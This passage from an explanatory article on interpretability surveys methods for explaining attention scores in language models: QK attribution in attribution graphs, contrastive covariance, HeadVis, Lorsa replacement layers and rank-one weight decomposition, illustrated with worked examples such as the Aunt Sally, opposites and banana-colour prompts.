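A large model has thousands of heads and a long prompt has millions of token pairs, so before using QK attribution we need to know which score to explain. Kamath and colleagues use attribution graphs to find it. The nodes of an attribution graph are the features active on one prompt, and each edge shows how much an earlier feature contributes to a later one.

Anthropic's original graphs used frozen attention patterns and added up the effects of all heads. An edge could therefore connect a word in the prompt to the answer without showing which heads were involved or why they attended where they did. Kamath and colleagues say this made the graph useless on many prompts, because the choice of where to attend was the whole computation.

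Splitting an edge among heads is hard when its two features are several layers apart. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any head or skip the layer, which makes 13 options. Over five layers that is 13⁵ = 371,293 routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses one layer only. The attention part of an edge from feature s at token p to feature u at token t is then

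`Σ_n a_s(p) a_u(t) · A_n(t,p) · f_s W_OV,n f_u^T`

and the term for head n is that head's loading. Apart from the two activations, it is the same product of attention weight and OV entry as in the weighted sum of values.

However, edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues also tried two kinds of features tied to the attention layers, but the reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graph.

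### Aunt Sally

In the text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends on a second "Aunt", the old graph had a strong edge from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". This edge showed that the model had attended to the right name, but not how it found that name.

QK attribution on the heads with high loadings showed two ways of matching. One favours any name token, while the other favours names of aunts and uncles. The second requires the "Sally" position to hold the information that the name belongs to an aunt, so Kamath and colleagues also traced how that information got there. Nearly all the strong edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" ran through one small set of heads. Those heads' scores came mainly from "first name" features on the query side pairing with key-side features for a title that comes before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

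This is the induction mechanism with its previous-token head, except that the matching in both steps depends on more than which token is present or how far back it is. To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" in the input to the chosen heads' keys, leaving the values unchanged. The model then offered generic aunt names. The name was still available to copy, so this result supports the pair of features as a cause. The researchers left position aside, although it must play a part, since the head should find the most recent aunt when a text names several.

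In a text about Aunt Mary Sue that ends on "Aunt Mary", two matches add up inside one score. Query-side "Mary" features interact with key-side features for the token after "Mary". Independently, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, are weak. If we arrange the contributions in a table, the large entries are on the diagonal, so no single query direction paired with a single key direction could produce them. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification, because there were several other contributions. One was between the query-side bias and general name features, which gives these heads some tendency to attend to names whatever the current token is.

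### Opposites

Given a French sentence that asks for the opposite of "petit", the model answers "grand". The original graph connected features for "small" to features for "large" but didn't show what caused the reversal. The head loadings traced this connection to a limited set of heads, and the important query-side features included some for the concept of opposites. Suppressing those features made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

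*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studies the same kind of prompt in a model given extra training to make its attention sparse. Five key-query pairs in late layers accounted for 80% of the attribution between the features for "large" and the answer "small". Features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys, and features linked to the bracket at the end of the prompt drove the queries. The paper describes this as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues. Both studies do find that a few heads are mainly responsible for the answer, but in the intervention on Haiku, suppressing "opposite" had the larger effect on the query side.

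### Checking whether a statement is right

When Haiku is asked for a yes or no answer to whether the colour of a banana is yellow, it says "Yes". If "red" replaces "yellow", it says "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares, as they had expected. The features on "banana" that fed the two answers were similar and mostly generic, but the heads that carried them differed.

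One group, which they call concordance heads, carried the edge when the statement was true, and another, the discordance heads, carried it when the statement was false. In both groups the score came from colour features on the query side meeting banana features on the key side, with opposite signs:

| Pair of features | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | raises the score | lowers the score |
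| Red and banana | lowers the score | raises the score |

So the comparison happens in the QK matrix. A concordance head that attends to "banana" writes a feature for plausible properties, and a discordance head that attends there writes one for discordant statements. The discordance heads resemble the head in the same model that scores the foreign city above the domestic ones. The difference in sign also appears in the weights. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. Checking this doesn't require a dictionary of features.

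To test this account, Kamath and colleagues took the prompt with "yellow" and changed only the input to the heads' queries, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less from the colour to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No" at moderate strengths. Scaling a single head's output also flipped the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads required a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest this may be because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement and all have to agree, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

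The same heads also took part in checking sums. For "18+5=23", the query at "23" had features for numbers that are five apart, which paired with features for "5" on the key side. When "6" replaced "5", these pairs' contributions to the score changed sign. Again, there was no clear sign that the model had computed 23 before checking it.

### Multiple choice

In another prompt, the model must choose when World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answers "B", and the old graph had an edge from the "B" in the list to the answer. Kamath and colleagues had guessed that the model marks the correct option earlier on and then attends to the mark, and QK attribution supported this. A "correct answer" feature on the key side interacted with the query-side bias and with a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore favour correct answers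 at all times, and do so more strongly when a question calls for one.

They tested the mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B's tokens and adding it to the tokens of option A or C, and they report that the results confirmed the mechanism.

But this leaves open how the model knew that 1945 was right. The graph led back to features for 1945 as the end of the war and to the words of the question, but no further, because the inputs from other tokens consisted of error terms.

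### Contrastive covariance

Lee and colleagues get around the dictionary, and so its errors, by comparing queries and keys directly. Their method takes one property at a time:

1. Collect many queries. For each, take one key that matches it in the chosen property and one that doesn't, keeping everything else about the two keys the same.
2. Multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, which gives a d × d table. Average the tables for the matching keys and for the others, and subtract.
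3. Apply singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size. The number of pieces needed for 99% of the sum of squared entries estimates how many dimensions the property takes up. The pieces also give its directions in query space and in key space.

Steps 1 and 2 come down to

`D = einsum('nd,nm->dm', q, k_match - k_other) / N`

where n runs over the N examples. Take a head of width 2 whose first coordinate stands for colour and whose second stands for shape, each +1 or −1. Let the query be (c, h), the matching key (c, s) and the other key (−c, s), with s chosen at random. The difference between the keys is (2c, 0), so shape has already gone. Multiplying by the query gives the rows (2c², 0) and (2hc, 0). Since c² is always 1 and hc averages to zero, D has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). It has rank one and lies along the colour coordinate on both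 sides.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on the retrieval task mentioned earlier, where they knew the answer. The head chose among 16 source vectors, each carrying one of ten labels. They used different random matrices to embed the hidden properties in the sources and in the query token, so the head couldn't just look for similar vectors. Each property took 2 to 6 dimensions in heads of width 8 and 4 to 12 in heads of width 16. The heads returned the right label 99% of the time, except on one version of the task at width 8, where they were right about 85% of the time.

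When the two properties together needed fewer dimensions than the head had, the method correctly recovered the number of dimensions for each. Otherwise, the properties shared dimensions and the method reported too few. In a real head, where nobody knows the true number, a low rank could therefore mean either a simple property or a compressed one. Interventions supported the recovered directions. Swapping two keys' coordinates in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one vector to the other, while swapping them in random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

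In Llama 3.1-8B, the method helped separate two ways of answering a question like "Which box is the jam in?" after a list of objects and boxes. A head can attend to the box in the same place in the order as the jam, or to the box that goes with the word "jam". Lee and colleagues used 3,000 prompts with nine pairs each, and kept the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. To isolate order, they asked about the same object in every prompt while varying its place in the list. To isolate the word, they asked about a different object in a copy of the prompt. Exchanging either the order component or the word component moved some of the attention to another box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging random directions had a negligible effect.

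The recovered directions also split a score. Lee and colleagues project the query onto the order directions, then project the remainder onto the word directions, and keep what is left:

`q = q_order + q_word + q_rest`

The dot product of each part of the query with a key, divided by √d, is that part's contribution to the score. In one head, the word part contributed more than the order part. Each part favoured a different wrong box, which would be easy to miss after softmax. If the word and order directions overlap, the set projected first gets the shared part of the score. Some of each score came from q_rest, the remainder of the query, which can't be labelled without guessing another property.

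Lee and colleagues also ran the method on Qwen 3-4B. Even a well-chosen contrast may not match the units that a head uses. In the retrieval task, they defined each property as one unit with several dimensions, but heads with enough dimensions split it into independent components.

### One head, many texts

Studying one prompt shows only what a head does on that prompt. Kamath and colleagues expected the attention heads they studied to do other things on other prompts. Luger and colleagues investigated this with HeadVis, which runs QK attribution on examples from a wide range of text.

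Some heads turned out to work more generally than their usual description suggests. The common test for induction heads measures how much a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It finds heads in early layers that match identical tokens, but it misses many heads in the middle layers that match more loosely. In a poem, one such head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", though "gleam" had not occurred before. The largest pair in the score was a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Only the matching is loose, since the head copies in the ordinary way, reading a line break and making a line break more likely. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list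 with the first item of another.

Another head, in an early layer, has at least three unrelated behaviours:

- From a line break, it attends to the previous line break, which helps the model keep track of line width. This was the only behaviour that earlier work had described.
- From the second part of a long word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret".
- From the last three digits of a year to the "1" in front, since the tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776".

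The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed three separate clusters, one for each behaviour, when projected onto the few directions in which they varied most. For the years, QK attribution always gave a sensible pair, the digit "1" on the key side and the particular three digits on the query side. When Luger and colleagues ran through the years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986, not up to 1999 as anyone would expect from these pairs. Nothing in the attention patterns or attributions had indicated this limit. Each attribution was correct for its own example, but together they didn't provide a rule for predicting the head's attention on new examples.

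The head that picks the answer in multiple-choice questions was harder to classify. Its strongest examples included sentiment labels and dialogues between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. Each example involved a different set of features, and the queries, keys and outputs did not form separate clusters. Still, the pairs had a common form, with a key feature for content the model had marked as relevant and a query feature for being about to produce that kind of content. Luger and colleagues also found that features for relevant content that were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream pointed in similar directions after projection through W_K. Their best guess is that the head does a single, general thing, but they are not fully convinced, and they can't check this against every example without a precise description of what the head does.

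Softmax also lets a head attend to token A if it is present and otherwise to token B, by scoring A higher. Luger and colleagues examined one pair of tokens at a time, so they would not have seen this behaviour, and they don't know how common it is.

### Replacing attention layers

If one head can have several behaviours, and several heads may share a behaviour, heads are awkward to explain individually. A few groups have tried to replace an attention layer with a larger number of simpler parts.

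In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues first trained a layer with very many heads to imitate the original, with a penalty that favoured simple heads. Some of the new heads were recognisable, but the results were messy and the training was hard to improve. They then moved on to multi-token transcoders. In these, an encoder reads each source token and computes how active every feature is there. Each feature's own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns then carries that activity to other tokens, where a decoder writes the feature's direction.

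Many of the 100,000 features on a layer of an 18-layer model were easy to interpret. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Jermyn and colleagues also trained a version in which each feature had to rely on a single head. It generally needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features attended between unrelated tokens more often. This is moderate evidence that attention layers spread some behaviours over several heads. But the transcoders reuse the model's own attention patterns, so they show what moves and from where, but not why a head attends there.

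Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from query features and key features, letting each query feature interact with just one key feature. When every interaction had rank one, the rebuilt patterns were still far from the originals. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't improve it. Some were quite specific, for instance to surnames. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that the rank-one form was too simple.

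He, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, using a design that worked. Their replacement layer, Lorsa, has thousands of heads, each reading one direction and writing one direction. Only the most active heads are used at each token. Quality dropped sharply when they also made the queries and keys narrow, so they kept those at full width and saved memory by sharing them among groups of heads.

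| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads per layer in the model | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

One Lorsa head in Pythia does induction only for the word "you". Its query side responds to a current token that often comes before "you", such as "thank", and its key side responds to a "you" that followed the same token earlier. In the original model, two induction heads share this job almost equally. He et al. report that about a quarter of their Lorsa heads are spread over several of the original model's heads. In Llama, three Lorsa heads move the first number in "36+62=" to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number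 that fits all three.

Luger et al. point out that limiting each unit to writing in one direction has a drawback, because it splits a head that copies many different things into many units. He et al., for example, list separate induction heads for "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. These may be distinct mechanisms or parts of a single one.

The same team, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, has since combined Lorsa with a replacement for the MLP layers in Qwen3-1.7B. According to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), anyone has been able to generate attribution graphs for that model on the website Neuronpedia since April 2026. For each Lorsa head in a graph, the site lists the features and pairs of features that contributed most to its attention, so people can use QK attribution on an open model without having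 to train anything. However, Lorsa learns its own query and key weights, and He and colleagues found that these are not simply copies of the model's. The listed pairs therefore explain exactly why the replacement attends somewhere, but they are only a hypothesis about the original model, which could be tested by intervening on its heads.

### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues leave the model's attention in place and split its weight matrices. Each W_Q and W_K in a layer becomes a sum of rank-one pieces, and each piece reads one direction of the residual stream and writes into the query or key space of all the heads at once. Training pushes the pieces to sum to the original weights, with as many as possible removable on any given text without changing the output. The removals include combinations chosen to change the output the most. Substituting the two sums into the score formula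 gives one term for each pair of a query piece and a key piece, with the rotation for distance included. The terms have the same form as in QK attribution, but the pieces come from the weights, so there is no error term for the activations. Any error comes from the part of the weights that the pieces don't cover.

The model they split has 67 million parameters. In the second attention layer, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were in use, which makes 720 possible pairs for each head and distance. Three of the pairs show the range:

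- **Recent tokens.** A query piece and a key piece that are both needed on more than 96% of tokens have a strong positive interaction at short distances, in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it, and removing any other query piece had no visible effect on it.
- **Punctuation.** The same query piece interacts with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and some common joining words, mainly at longer distances.
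- **"It is".** The pair that detects "it" followed by a form of "to be" is overzealous: it often makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

In the first case, heads share one behaviour, and an intervention supports this. Luger and colleagues were asking for more when they wrote in May 2026 that they knew of no confirmed case of a feature in superposition across heads in a real language model. They wanted a behaviour that is hard to see in any one head and becomes clear only when several are taken together, but attention to recent tokens is visible in each head separately.

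Trust in the pieces should depend on how the model behaves without the supposedly unimportant ones. With all pieces in place, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Scaling each piece by its estimated importance for the text raised the loss to 2.99, the level of a model trained with about 9% of the original's computing power. The decomposition was fairly robust when an algorithm spent 20 steps searching for the most harmful removal, but broke down completely at 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand every such attack, but it is undecided which ones it should withstand. No one has yet published a decomposition of this kind for a model anywhere near the size of Haiku.
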